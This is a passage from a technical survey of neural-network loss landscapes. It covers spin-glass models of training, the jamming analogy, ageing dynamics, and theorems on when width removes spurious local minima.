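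Choromanska and colleagues also assume a uniform spread, meaning that every ordered product of p distinct values occurs on about the same number of paths. With 100 values there are a million ordered triples, one for each path. The original network's 20,100 weights form about 8 trillion ordered triples, but only a million of these occur, each with one weight from every layer. If the frequencies are uneven by up to a factor c either way, they prove that the idealised output has a correlation of at least 1/c² with the uneven one, which guarantees only 0.25 for c = 2.

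Finally, the argument needs a **spherical constraint**, meaning that the squares of the Λ values must have a fixed sum. Baskerville and colleagues find this easy to justify because practitioners often add a penalty on large weights. But a penalty does not fix the size of the weights, and without one they can keep growing. This matters for cross-entropy loss because a network that classifies every training example correctly can bring the loss towards zero by scaling up its output.

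The last step is to express the loss in terms of the output. For the absolute error |Yₜ − Y|, Choromanska and colleagues set the two possible labels Yₜ to S and −S, where S is the largest value the idealised output can take. The output then never overshoots its label, so the loss is S − Y or S + Y. For the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − YₜY), they replace the maximum with another coin flip, independent of the output. Either way, the loss is linear in the output. The label drops out too, because the random couplings are as likely to be positive as negative. Apart from constants, the loss is then the p-spin energy, with the Λ weight values as spins and the path inputs as couplings. The degree p is the number of layers of weights.

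If real networks met these assumptions, the results on p-spin landscapes would apply to them. A large network would have almost no local minima above the threshold, and those below it would lie in a narrow band above the global minimum. Choromanska and colleagues conjecture that stochastic gradient descent ends in this band and that the minima there do well on test data. Finding the global minimum would take exponentially long, but they consider this irrelevant in practice because the global minimum often overfits.

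"Large" here refers to Λ, which grows much more slowly than the number of weights. In the example with Λ = 100, the leading exponential for the number of minima is e^1.3, or about 4. To get half a million minima, the network needs 1,000 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each, or about two million weights.

### A thousand networks of each size

Choromanska and colleagues compared the theory with real training. They shrank the MNIST images to 10 × 10 pixels and trained 1,000 networks with one hidden layer at each of five widths, from 25 to 500 hidden neurons, starting each network from different random weights. The narrow networks ended with widely varying losses, some of them high. As the width grew, the distribution of final losses narrowed, much like the distribution of final energies in their spin-glass simulations. They also computed Hessians for networks with up to 100 hidden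 neurons. Every solution they checked was a minimum or a saddle with only about 1% negative eigenvalues.

The narrowing is evidence that wide networks reach similar losses, but it gives little support to the spin-glass derivation. A network with one hidden layer has two layers of weights, so it corresponds to p = 2, which is not glassy. For any given couplings, descent from almost every starting point would reach the same energy. The model therefore predicts no poor minima even in the narrowest network, and it cannot explain why they were common at small widths and rare at large ones.

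The histograms also show test loss, while the theory is about training loss. Before comparing widths, Choromanska and colleagues divided the losses by a fitted function of the width to make the averages similar. The spread still shrank as width increased after this rescaling.

They measured the correlation between training and test loss at each width as well:

| Hidden neurons | Correlation |
|---|---|
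| 25 | 0.76 |
| 50 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.60 |
| 250 | 0.53 |
| 500 | 0.41 |

They take the decline in correlation as a sign that searching for the lowest possible training loss does little to improve test performance. Part of the decline may be purely statistical, because when the training losses of different runs are nearly equal, they can account for little of the variation in test loss.

### What disappears with the dataset

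The real training loss sums the errors of one set of weights on n particular examples. The p-spin energy has random couplings instead of examples. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, points out that the targets are also missing, so the reduced loss is the same whatever the network is supposed to learn. Because the energy doesn't depend on n either, the model would give the same landscape for 500 examples as for a million, and it cannot represent over-parameterisation in the sense of more weights than training constraints.

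This is why the model predicts that training will stall in cases where real networks keep improving. In the example, the spin glass has 100 adjustable numbers and a million independent couplings. No setting of the numbers can satisfy all the couplings, and descent gets stuck at settings that satisfy some at the expense of others. The real network has 20,100 weights and, with one output and 5,000 training images, only 5,000 constraints to meet. It may well be able to meet them all.

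For the absolute error, we can calculate how much loss should remain when descent stalls at the threshold. At random weights the output is small compared with S, so the loss starts near S, and it is zero at the ground state. Stopping at the threshold would therefore leave about 1.5% of the starting loss for p = 3, and 11% for p = 10. Sagun and colleagues' network with two hidden layers also has p = 3, and its cross-entropy ended at 0.00014. That is 0.006% of 2.3, the cross-entropy of a ten-way classifier that gives every class equal probability. The comparison is rough because the losses are different, but the remaining fraction is more than 100 times smaller than predicted.

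Making the loss linear in the output also changes its curvature. The Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian contains the second derivative of the loss with respect to the output, which is zero for a linear loss. The spin-glass model therefore keeps only the other part, which is weighted by the training errors and vanishes when a real network with squared error fits its data. The upward curvature at the spin glass's minima comes from the spherical constraint, which shifts the Hessian's eigenvalues. Without this shift, about half of them would be negative at every energy.

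Averaging over activations can remove bad minima that the actual network has. A single ReLU neuron with loss (1 − v·max(u, 0))² has spurious local minima wherever u is negative. If the neuron is instead on with probability ρ, independently of u, its average output is ρuv. The loss of that average output, (1 − ρuv)², has no spurious minima.

### Repairs and later models

In *Open Problem* (2015), Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous called their assumptions "possibly unrealistic" and asked whether some could be dropped. According to Kawaguchi, they singled out the assumption that inputs are independent, because paths in a real network share inputs.

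Kawaguchi's answer keeps weaker forms of two of their seven assumptions, both about the coin flips, and discards the other five. The loss still depends on the dataset and the targets, but it becomes the squared error of a deep linear network, which Kawaguchi proves has no spurious local minima under mild conditions on the data. So the coin flips alone do not produce the spin glass's exponentially many minima, which come from the discarded assumptions.

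Chaudhari and Soatto (2015), in *On the Energy Landscape of Deep Networks*, replace the assumption of independent paths with an assumption of sparse random weights. Each neuron has few non-zero connections, so dependent paths exist but contribute little to the loss. Chaudhari and Soatto still round the weights to a limited set of values and place these values on a sphere. Their derivation also treats the weights as random draws, although training changes them.

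Chaudhari and Soatto then add a random magnetic field, a term linear in the spins. Below a critical field strength, proportional to √(p(p−2)), the landscape has exponentially many minima, and well above it only one. They use this in a training method that starts with a strong field and gradually weakens it, which improved test error on MNIST and CIFAR-10. As they note, any penalty strong enough to overwhelm the data leaves a single minimum, so the method's success does not show that the original landscape was glassy.

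Baskerville and colleagues remove the restriction to ReLUs. They approximate an activation function by several straight pieces and choose among them at random, whereas Choromanska and colleagues chose at random between the two pieces of a ReLU. Pieces that do not pass through zero add non-random terms of lower degree to the p-spin energy. The number of critical points still grows at exactly the same exponential rates, and only the factors in front of the exponentials change. They also extend the argument to several outputs and to cross-entropy, again by making the loss linear in the outputs.

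This shows that the derivation does not depend on the ReLU. Baskerville and colleagues also see a weakness here, because the model's main predictions do not depend on the activation function, although that choice can make a large difference to training. They add that properties of the average landscape may matter little for an algorithm that runs for a realistic time.

Other researchers adopted the spin glass as a model without deriving it from a network. Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2021), in *A Spin Glass Model for the Loss Surfaces of Generative Adversarial Networks*, did this for pairs of networks in which one produces synthetic data and the other is trained to distinguish it from real data. They use two interacting spin glasses, each defined on its own sphere, so they do not assume that training minimises a single function. They acknowledge that the Hessians of real networks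 do not have the overall eigenvalue distribution that a spin glass implies.

Baskerville (2023), in *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks*, responds to that mismatch by studying the spacings between neighbouring eigenvalues instead of their overall distribution. In real networks, these spacings do behave like those of a random matrix, and Baskerville uses this fact to build more general models of the Hessian. However, the spacings are not evidence of glassiness, because adding a large multiple of the identity to a random matrix makes every eigenvalue positive, as in the Hessian of a convex function, without changing the spacings.

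Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Loss Landscapes through the Lens of Spin Glass Theory*, make no assumptions about weights or data and compare trained networks directly. In some spin glasses, the low-energy states form clusters within clusters. They trained networks with one hidden layer up to 200 times each on MNIST, reordered the neurons to make the solutions comparable, and measured the distances between them. With Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, the distribution of distances had one peak for networks with 256 hidden neurons and five for networks with 1,024. This clustering did not appear with plain stochastic gradient descent, so it reflects the training method at least as much as the landscape. They also arranged the solutions in a tree, but the tree alone does not show that the clusters are nested, because their clustering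 algorithm returns a tree for any set of points.

Another line of work restores what the original derivation dropped. Baskerville and colleagues describe models that add a fixed "spike" to the random couplings to represent a true signal in the data. If the signal is strong enough, the landscape can become simple. *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes* (2026) goes further and applies the Kac–Rice method to the loss on a dataset. It applies the method to phase retrieval, the problem of recovering a signal from measurements that record magnitudes but not signs. This keeps the examples and the non-linearity, but the model amounts to a single neuron, whereas the spin-glass argument was meant to explain deep networks.

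## Tests of the glass analogy: ageing, trapping and jamming

If a network's training loss behaves like the energy of a p-spin glass, training should slow down over time and stop above the lowest possible loss. Researchers can test both predictions on real training runs, whether or not the assumptions behind the spin-glass derivation are realistic. The outcome depends mostly on whether the network is large enough to fit its training data. Networks that are too small behave much like glasses, while larger ones also slow down but still reach the lowest possible loss.

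### Training as a quench

Baity-Jesi, Sagun and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Dynamics*, compared training with a quench, the sudden cooling after which a spin glass gets stuck. Random initial weights correspond to the hot starting state, and the noise in stochastic gradient descent corresponds to the heat that remains. They trained four networks on standard image sets with a fixed step size:

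- a toy network with one hidden layer of 10,000 ReLU neurons and a squared-error loss
- a fully connected network with layers of 100, 100 and 10 neurons and about 90,000 weights
- a small convolutional network, which reuses the same weights at every position in an image, with about 60,000 weights
- ResNet18, a much larger convolutional network with about 20 million weights

Most runs continued long after the network had classified every training image correctly.

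Besides the loss, they tracked how far the weights moved. For a network with N weights, the mean-square displacement between an earlier time t′ and a later time t is

D(t, t′) = (1/N) Σᵢ (wᵢ(t) − wᵢ(t′))².

In a steady state, D depends only on the elapsed time, t − t′, whereas in an ageing system the same displacement takes longer when t′ is later.

Training went through three stages. At first the loss stayed roughly constant, and the displacement D did not depend on the age of the run. The networks then aged while the loss fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of time, so each equal reduction took several times as long as the last. Finally, the loss came close to zero and the ageing stopped. The weights kept moving, but when Baity-Jesi and colleagues divided D by the strength of the gradient noise, the curves for different starting times coincided, and D grew roughly in proportion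 to the elapsed time. This is diffusion, in which noise moves the weights randomly across a nearly flat region of the landscape. The ResNet18 runs were too short to show this last stage cleanly.

For comparison, Baity-Jesi and colleagues solved the equations for the 3-spin model after a quench to a temperature of 0.5. As expected, its energy levelled off above the ground state and it kept ageing. Its displacement also plateaued before rising further, whereas the networks' curves had no plateau.

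The slowdown is weak evidence of bad minima. The toy network aged too, although it closely resembles a model that Freeman and Bruna had shown to have no barriers when the hidden layer is large enough. Baity-Jesi and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the growing number of nearly flat directions as the loss falls. Even a convex bowl can produce this kind of ageing. If its curvature is 1 in one direction and 0.001 in another, gradient descent takes about a thousand times as long to converge along the second as along the first.

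They then cut the toy network to 10 hidden neurons, leaving about 31,000 weights, and trained it on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The loss now levelled off above zero, and the displacement looked much like that of the 3-spin model. Curves for different ages coincided at short times, and the rise that followed started later in older runs. Baity-Jesi and colleagues conjectured a sharp transition between an easy phase, in which bad local minima play no role, and a hard phase with a rough landscape. They left open whether the small network had no good minimum or would take too long to find one.

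### Unsatisfied examples as contacts

Packed particles have a transition of this kind. At low density they can all fit without touching, but at a critical density they jam, pressing against one another to form a disordered solid. In *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape*, Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019) proposed that networks undergo a similar transition when they have too many examples to fit.

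They consider P training examples with labels yᵢ of +1 or −1, and define the shortfall on each as sᵢ = ½ − yᵢf(xᵢ). An example is satisfied if its shortfall is zero or negative, which means that the output has the right sign and a magnitude of at least ½. The loss is a quadratic form of the hinge loss:

L = (1/P) Σᵢ ½ max(0, sᵢ)².

A satisfied example contributes nothing to the loss, just as two particles that don't touch exert no force on each other. An unsatisfied example acts like a contact between two overlapping particles, with a force proportional to the overlap:

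| Packed particles | Neural network |
|---|---|
| positions | weights |
| pair of particles | training example |
| pair in contact | unsatisfied example |
| size of the overlap | shortfall sᵢ |
| energy | loss |
| density | examples per weight, P/N |

The choice of loss matters little for performance. On a strong CIFAR-10 classifier, Geiger and colleagues measured test errors between 3.61% and 3.82% with a hinge loss, compared with 3.72% with cross-entropy. Cross-entropy also has a transition, but it is blurred because the loss never reaches exactly zero and the weights keep growing.

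The analogy leads to a simple argument about when bad minima can exist. Let K be the number of unsatisfied examples. Only they contribute to the Hessian, which splits into the same two parts as for squared error:

∇²L = (1/P) Σ ∇sᵢ∇sᵢᵀ + (1/P) Σ sᵢ∇²sᵢ,

where both sums run over the K unsatisfied examples.

Each term of the first sum adds curvature in only one direction, so with K terms the first part is flat along a space of at least N − K dimensions. Suppose the second part has N₋ negative eigenvalues, so that it curves downwards throughout a space of N₋ dimensions. If N₋ is greater than K, the dimensions of these two spaces add up to more than N, so the spaces must share a direction. The loss curves downwards along that direction, and the point is not a minimum. A minimum with positive loss can therefore exist only if K, the number of unsatisfied examples, is at least N₋.

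In networks with the smooth activation tanh, Geiger and colleagues found that about 43% of the second part's eigenvalues were negative. If such a network has 1,000 weights and 300 examples, the first part is flat in at least 700 dimensions, even when every example is unsatisfied, and the second curves downwards in about 430. These spaces overlap in at least 130 dimensions, so no bad minimum is possible. In general, K can't exceed P, so tanh networks have no bad minima once N is above about 2.3P.

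For ReLU networks, about half the eigenvalues are negative, which alone would give a limit of 2P. But a ReLU network's loss has kinks, and a point can sit at the bottom of a kink even where the Hessian has negative curvature. Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2019), in *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning*, estimate that kinks affect 21% to 25% of directions, which raises the limit to about 4P.

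This is not a proof, because the share of negative eigenvalues comes from measurements and, for ReLU networks on random data, from a non-rigorous argument. The reasoning also requires the output to respond to nearly all of the weights. A single ReLU neuron that is off for every example violates this condition, so it stays stuck however few examples there are. A large network can fail in the same way if the offsets in one layer are so negative that no neuron in that layer ever activates. Spigler and colleagues found that, with sensible initial weights, only one direction in weight space per hidden neuron had no effect on the output. Moving in that direction scales a ReLU neuron's incoming weights up and its outgoing weights down by the same factor.

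### The measured transition

Geiger and colleagues first looked for the transition with random inputs and coin-flip labels, so there was no pattern to learn. They trained networks with about 8,000 weights and two, three or five hidden layers. Up to 2.8 examples per weight, the networks satisfied every example. Above 2.9, the number of unsatisfied examples jumped to about 0.75 per weight. Between these values, training had not settled after 10 million steps.

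A network with 8,000 weights could therefore satisfy about 22,000 arbitrary labels. Slightly beyond the transition, the number of unsatisfied examples jumped to about 6,000. These examples fell short by small amounts, so few were misclassified. Depth did not visibly affect where the transition occurred.

Geiger and colleagues call every network on the fitting side over-parameterised, including those with fewer weights than examples. A network with fewer weights than examples can still fit them because each example only requires the output to exceed a margin, not to equal a particular number. For many examples, the output exceeds the margin by enough that they don't restrict small changes to the weights.

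The counting argument rules out bad minima in ReLU networks only above about 4 weights per example, whereas training succeeded in experiments with about 0.35, less than a tenth as many. Between these two values, bad minima may well exist, but training avoids them.

The transition occurred at a smaller network size when the task was to separate odd from even MNIST digits, with each image reduced to 10 numbers, than when the labels were random. For the digits, the number of unsatisfied examples jumped to about 0.5 per weight at the transition. Spigler and colleagues also found that the error on new data peaks at the transition, and that stopping training early removes the peak.

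The size of the jump shows which kind of particle the networks resemble. When two spheres touch, moving one sideways always increases the distance between their centres, by Pythagoras' theorem. The second part of the Hessian is therefore negative in every direction, so a stable packing needs at least N contacts. Exactly at the transition it can't have more than N, because every contact is an equation that the N coordinates must satisfy. So spheres jam with one contact per coordinate. Ellipses can jam with fewer, because rotating an ellipse can push its long end into a neighbour, so the second part is no longer negative in every direction. The networks had 0.75 or 0.5 unsatisfied examples per weight, so they jam like ellipses.

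As the loss approaches zero at the transition, the second part of the Hessian vanishes and the first is flat in at least N − K directions, which is a quarter of all directions for the random labels and half for MNIST. The measured spectra of the first part had a spike of eigenvalues at zero, then a gap, then a broad range of positive eigenvalues. The p-spin model has no such spike at its threshold, because its eigenvalues thin out smoothly towards zero.

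Beyond the transition, the networks seem to end in local minima. Geiger and colleagues trained a tanh network with 2,232 weights on 11,000 random examples, far too many for it to fit. After 10 million steps, 11 Hessian eigenvalues were still negative. After 100 million, only 6 were, all tiny. The location of the transition also depended slightly on the training method. If training always found the global minimum, the method would make no difference, so some networks near the transition probably get stuck even though better weights exist.

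### Descent past spurious minima

Descent can succeed because there are too few examples to form bad minima. In some solvable models, there are exponentially many bad minima, but descent still doesn't reach them.

In *Passed & Spurious*, Sarao Mannelli, Krzakala and colleagues (2019) studied the spiked matrix-tensor model, where the task is to recover a hidden vector, the signal, from two noisy records. One record contains the products of all pairs of the signal's entries, with noise of variance v₂, and the other contains the products of all triples (or larger groups), with noise of variance v₃. The loss is the energy of a mixed spin glass plus two terms that fall as the estimate aligns with the signal. These two terms pull the estimate towards one good minimum in a landscape that the noise makes rough.

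They used the Kac–Rice formula to find the expected number of minima at each degree of alignment, and compared it with the behaviour of gradient descent in very high dimensions. The spurious minima disappear when the noise is low enough, but descent also succeeded at higher noise, where their expected number was still exponential. It could also be drastically slow where no spurious minima were left. So in this model, the number of spurious minima doesn't predict whether descent succeeds or how fast.

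Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues (2019), in *Who is Afraid of Big Bad Minima?*, worked out why. In high dimensions, a random start has almost no alignment with the signal, so descent begins as it would in a pure glass. It heads for the threshold minima, which are the highest, the most numerous and the flattest. The signal adds negative curvature in one direction, and for triples its strength relative to the random part of the Hessian is

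θ = (1/v₂) / √(2/v₃ + 1/v₂).

When θ is below 1, the random part hides this direction. Above 1, one eigenvalue separates from the semicircle formed by the others, and its eigenvector points partly towards the signal. Physicists call this the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. If the semicircle has radius 2 and centre c, the separated eigenvalue is c − θ − 1/θ. At a threshold minimum, the semicircle's lower edge is at zero, so c = 2 and the eigenvalue equals −(θ − 1)²/θ, which is negative when θ exceeds 1. The threshold minima then become saddles with a way down towards the signal.

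Deeper spurious minima have a larger c and remain minima for longer as 1/v₂ increases, but descent from a random start doesn't reach them. With v₃ = 1, θ reaches 1 at 1/v₂ = 2. Descent gets stuck at 1/v₂ = 1.9 but succeeds at 2.3, where spurious minima still exist. At 2.7 there are none left. The derivation is not rigorous, but its threshold agrees with numerical solutions of the equations for descent.

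The same sequence occurs in phase retrieval, where a single neuron that squares a weighted sum of its inputs is trained to recover the weights of a teacher neuron of the same form. In *Complex Dynamics in Simple Neural Networks*, Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues (2020) ran gradient descent with 16,384 weights and different numbers of examples. With 6 examples per weight, it got stuck. With 12, only some runs succeeded, and with 18 or 24 the loss fell quickly to zero.

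They also shuffled the labels, which removes the signal but keeps the randomness. The loss then settled at a level they identified as the threshold. Runs with the true labels first approached the same level. If there were enough examples, one Hessian eigenvalue then separated from the rest and the run escaped towards the teacher. An approximate calculation puts the critical ratio at 13.8 examples per weight in infinite dimensions. Smaller systems need fewer, and a run with 2,048 weights succeeded with 10 examples per weight. Descent still needs far more examples than approximate message passing, the best known fast algorithm, which needs 1.13 per weight.

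More examples help gradient descent avoid getting stuck in phase retrieval, but they make it more likely to get stuck in the jamming experiments. In phase retrieval, the same teacher generates every example, so a setting with zero loss exists for any number of examples, and each new one strengthens the pull towards it. The random labels in the jamming experiments have no common source, so each new example only adds another constraint on the weights.

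*When low-loss paths make a binary neuron trainable* (2026) describes a related result for a single neuron whose weights can take only two values. Local algorithms end up in flat, connected regions of solutions and seem unaffected by the isolated solutions elsewhere, even though those are the majority.

### Width and the curvature at the start

These solvable models have no hidden layer to widen. Annesi, Bocchi and Cammarota (2025), in *Overparametrization bends the landscape*, extend phase retrieval to students and teachers with several neurons, so a student can be over-parameterised, meaning that it has more neurons than its teacher. They study how many examples it takes before an eigenvector of the Hessian at random initial weights points partly towards the teacher.

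Widening the student generally reduces this number. For a teacher with m* neurons and a very wide student, the limit is

m*(a + 1)/2 examples per input dimension,

where a is a positive constant in the loss that keeps examples with very small targets from dominating. (The student's width must remain far below the input dimension.) As a approaches zero, the limit becomes m*/2. With fewer examples than that, no method of any kind can do better than guessing. The curvature at a random point therefore already contains information about the teacher almost as soon as the data do.

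For some values of a, however, adding neurons slightly raises the number of examples required in infinite dimensions. Simulations suggest that this effect disappears at practical sizes, where the informative direction shows up earlier than the theory predicts.

Annesi and colleagues report that Bonnaire, Biroli and Cammarota showed in 2024 that the initial curvature can steer gradient descent towards good minima in finite dimensions, and that this advantage changes slowly as the dimension grows. Annesi and colleagues themselves calculate only the initial curvature. They leave open whether a wider student also makes the threshold minima unstable sooner, which would explain more directly why width helps.

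### Structural glasses and other recent tests

The p-spin model is only one kind of glass. Window glass is a structural glass, whose disorder lies in the positions of its particles. In *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, Kerr Winter and Janssen (2024) looked for the typical behaviour of structural glasses in about ten thousand networks with six hidden layers. They trained the networks mostly to separate odd from even MNIST digits. The networks began to fit all 60,000 images when they had roughly 11,000 weights, or about 0.18 per image.

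After some ordinary training, they switched to Langevin dynamics at a fixed temperature and measured how long a tenth of the weights took to move more than a small set distance. In a structural glass, this kind of relaxation time grows without limit as the material cools towards its transition, and particles spend a long time rattling in cages formed by their neighbours before they escape.

The networks did neither. In networks too small to fit the data, the relaxation time rose as the temperature fell and then levelled off, because the slope of the loss kept the weights moving. These networks aged at low temperature, and networks with a penalty on large weights aged more strongly. Networks large enough to fit the data did not age. Their relaxation time grew without limit only as the temperature approached zero, because there was then neither slope nor noise to move the weights.

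This is compatible with the ageing that Baity-Jesi and colleagues saw in large networks while the loss was falling. Kerr Winter and Janssen started measuring later, when the large networks had reached almost zero loss and were already in the final, diffusive stage.

The effect of the weight penalty is less clear. It removes the flat regions of zero loss, so it could in principle make a large network glassy. But the penalised networks in the ageing test had only 30 neurons per layer, too few to fit the data even without the penalty. Baity-Jesi and colleagues saw no marked difference when they added a penalty.

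On MNIST, all three groups did share one feature with structural glasses. At low temperature, their weights split into a mobile set and a nearly immobile one. In penalised networks, the share of weights that stayed near their starting values also followed a power law in temperature that glass theory predicts. But Kerr Winter and Janssen showed that a plain quadratic bowl gives almost the same result, so this apparent match came from the penalty alone.

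Newer papers still report ageing. *Liquid and solid layers in a thermal deep learning machine* (2025) describes a loss that falls with the logarithm of time, while some layers rearrange like a liquid and others stay frozen like a solid. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) examines grokking, in which a network starts to do well on new data long after it has fitted its training data. Copies of the network that branched off at the start of training drifted apart in two steps separated by a plateau, while copies that branched off later stayed nearly identical for much longer. The plateau is the better evidence of glassiness, because late copies would also stay close together in a convex landscape.

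*High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) derives the equations that training would follow if very wide networks with quadratic activations aged. The derivation assumes ageing, so it is not evidence that such networks age.

The glass analogy works best for networks too small to fit their data. Their training slows with age and stops at a positive loss, probably in local minima, although jammed ellipses describe those minima better than the p-spin model does. In networks large enough to fit their data, only the slowdown remains, and it doesn't require barriers. In the solvable models with a teacher, descent also approaches the threshold first, but enough data turns the minima there into saddles.

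## Local minima: which ones width removes and which remain

Extra neurons, like extra data, can turn spurious local minima into saddles. But they don't remove all of them, and some networks have spurious minima at any width. Theorems on whether width removes spurious minima look contradictory mainly because they concern different properties of the landscape.

### Four properties of a landscape

The strongest claim about local minima is that a landscape has no spurious ones. A weaker claim is that it has no strict spurious ones. A strict local minimum is lower than every other point near it, so a minimum on a flat stretch isn't strict.

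A landscape can also lack bad basins. A bad basin is a bounded region that contains no global minimum, where the loss at every point just outside is higher than at any point inside. Its floor may be flat, so it need not contain a strict minimum.

The fourth property concerns sublevel sets. A sublevel set contains all weights with a loss of at most some level c. It is connected if any two of its points can be joined by a path along which the loss never exceeds c. Otherwise it splits into separate pieces, and a piece without a global minimum is called a spurious valley.

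Two one-variable landscapes show the difference between a flat stretch and a basin:

```
   flat step                  flat-floored pit

 \                           \
  \                           \         __
   \                           \       /  \
    \_____                      \_____/    \
          \                                 \
           \       /                         \       /
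            \_____/                           \_____/
```

A flat step partway down a slope and a flat-bottomed pit above the global minimum both have spurious local minima in the middle of their flat stretch, and none of these minima is strict. A path can leave the step without the loss rising, by moving along the flat stretch until it reaches the downhill slope, but any path out of the pit must first climb.

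| Landscape | No spurious minima | No strict spurious minima | No bad basins | Connected sublevel sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flat step | no | yes | yes | yes |
| flat-floored pit | no | yes | no | no |
| ½(ab − 1)² | yes | yes | yes | no |

The single ReLU neuron with loss (1 − v·max(u, 0))² behaves like the flat step. When u is negative, v can change to 1 without affecting the loss, and increasing u past zero then lowers the loss.

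With one hidden neuron, the loss ½(ab − 1)² has no spurious minima, but its global minima form two separate curves. Any path between them has to reach a loss of at least ½, so the points with loss below ½ form two disconnected regions. Adding a second hidden neuron connects the curves. The output is then a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, which doesn't change if (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂) rotate by the same angle. Rotating both by 180° reverses the sign of every weight and leads from one original curve to the other while the loss stays at zero.

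If a global minimum exists, connected sublevel sets rule out spurious valleys, and therefore bad basins and strict spurious minima, but not flat spurious minima, as the step example shows. A landscape without bad basins can still have a spurious valley if the loss keeps decreasing towards a value above the global minimum without reaching that value.

### Linear networks

Kawaguchi's theorem shows that deep linear networks have the strongest property, that every local minimum is global. Sun and colleagues give a slightly stronger version for squared error, which requires only that no input coordinate is a linear combination of the others across the dataset, and that the same is true of the target coordinates.

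The proof sketch starts by multiplying the weight matrices together into a single matrix R. The layers can produce any R whose rank is at most the width of the narrowest layer, so training amounts to finding the best linear fit of limited rank. That limited-rank problem has no spurious local minima, and every local minimum of the network has the same loss as some local minimum of the limited-rank problem.

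This theorem holds at any width, even with a single neuron in every hidden layer, so it can't explain why wide networks are easier to train than narrow ones. Connected sublevel sets do require some width, as the example with one and two neurons shows. Freeman and Bruna proved that sublevel sets are connected for deep linear networks and for very wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

### A layer as wide as the dataset

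For nonlinear networks, the main positive theorems require a hidden layer with at least as many neurons as there are training examples. If this is the last hidden layer and it has m neurons, its activations on the n training examples form an n × m matrix Z. The network's outputs on these examples are Zc, where c is the vector of output weights.

If the matrix Z of last-hidden-layer outputs on the n training examples has rank n, then for any targets y, some output weights c* satisfy Zc* = y. If the earlier layers stay fixed and the output weights c move in a straight line towards c*, every residual has shrunk by the factor 1 − t after a fraction t of the way. The squared loss is then (1 − t)² times its starting value, so it falls to zero along the line. A point where Z has rank n therefore can't be a spurious local minimum. Nguyen and Hein proved results of this kind for deep networks.

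When Z has rank below n, an arbitrarily small change to the earlier weights raises the rank to n for many smooth activations. The change may increase the loss slightly, but a descending path leads from the new point to zero loss. This rules out bad basins, because the walls of a basin have some positive height. After a small enough change, the loss would still be below the top of the walls, and a descending path could not leave the basin.

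Li, Ding and Sun extended this conclusion to every continuous activation, including ReLU, and every loss convex in the output. Their theorem also assumes that some input coordinate takes a different value on every example. Smoothness doesn't matter because a smooth activation can approximate any continuous one as closely as desired. The walls of a bad basin would survive a close enough approximation. The smooth network would then have a bad basin too, which the earlier result rules out.

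Sun and colleagues also state a theorem that rules out spurious valleys at the same width. It requires a strictly monotonic activation whose outputs cover all real numbers, so it doesn't apply to ReLU or the sigmoid.

A width of n − 1 is not always enough. For any n distinct one-dimensional inputs, Li, Ding and Sun found targets and a network with n − 1 hidden neurons that has a strict spurious minimum, though both the targets and the activations are special. A width of n is far beyond normal practice, since the 60,000 training images of MNIST would require 60,000 neurons in one layer. It is also a much stronger condition than having more weights than constraints, because each neuron has many weights.

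Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna found a condition on width that rules out spurious valleys in networks with one hidden layer, regardless of the number of examples. It is enough for the hidden layer to be at least as wide as the number of linearly independent functions of the input that a neuron can compute as its incoming weights vary. With the activation z² and d inputs, that number is d(d + 1)/2, or 55 for 10 inputs. For ReLU with several inputs, it is infinite, so only a finite dataset can limit it. According to Ding, Li and Sun (2019), in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations*, Venturi and colleagues also showed that for a broad class of activations, a suitably chosen distribution of inputs produces spurious minima at any width.

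### Spurious minima at any width

An older theorem made the stronger claim that a network with one hidden layer of at least n sigmoid neurons, φ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), has no spurious local minima. The proof relied on showing that a small nudge from any point leads to a descending path. That doesn't rule out spurious minima, because a point on a flat step can be one even though a nudge from it also leads to a way down.

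Ding and colleagues showed that the theorem itself is false. They had conjectured that wide networks with suitable activations have no spurious minima, and they proved it for one and two training examples. The proof failed for three examples, which led them to a counterexample.

In a small example of their construction, the inputs −1, 0 and 1 have targets 0, 1 and 0. The network has any number of sigmoid neurons, each with incoming weight 0 and offset −1. The neurons have equal positive output weights, chosen so that the output is 1/3 for every input. The loss is then ½(1/9 + 4/9 + 1/9) = 1/3.

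The sigmoid curves upwards wherever its argument is negative. After any small enough change to the weights, every argument is still negative and every output weight still positive. The network's output g is therefore still a convex function of the input x. For any g, the loss equals

1/3 + (g(−1) − 2g(0) + g(1))/3 + ½ Σᵢ (g(xᵢ) − 1/3)².

If g is convex, g(0) is at most the average of g(−1) and g(1), so the middle term can't be negative. No small change then lowers the loss, so the starting point is a local minimum. But three sigmoid neurons are enough to fit three examples exactly, so this minimum is spurious at every width of three or more.

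This minimum is also flat, and a path of constant loss leads out of it. We can raise the offsets of two neurons from −1 to above 0 while reducing their output weights to keep their contributions the same, so the loss stays at 1/3 throughout. The sigmoid curves downwards above zero, so giving the two neurons small incoming weights of opposite sign now produces a bump and lowers the loss. With three or more neurons, the network therefore has a spurious minimum but no bad basin, as the positive theorem requires.

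Gradient descent doesn't follow this route, though, because the gradient is zero along the level part. If it starts close enough to the original point, it gets stuck on the flat region. Gradient descent can therefore fail even when there are no bad basins.

The general theorem of Ding and colleagues shows that for almost any input data, some targets create a spurious minimum. It covers networks of any depth and width, as long as the last hidden layer has at least two neurons. The activation must be smooth and curved on some small interval, with a non-zero value and slope there. Any continuous activation is arbitrarily close to one of this kind. The theorem also needs at least three examples, and more than d²/2 + 3d/2 of them for d input dimensions. That threshold is 5,150 for 100 dimensions but 308,504 for the 784 pixels of a full-size MNIST image, so the theorem does not cover MNIST, which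 has fewer examples.

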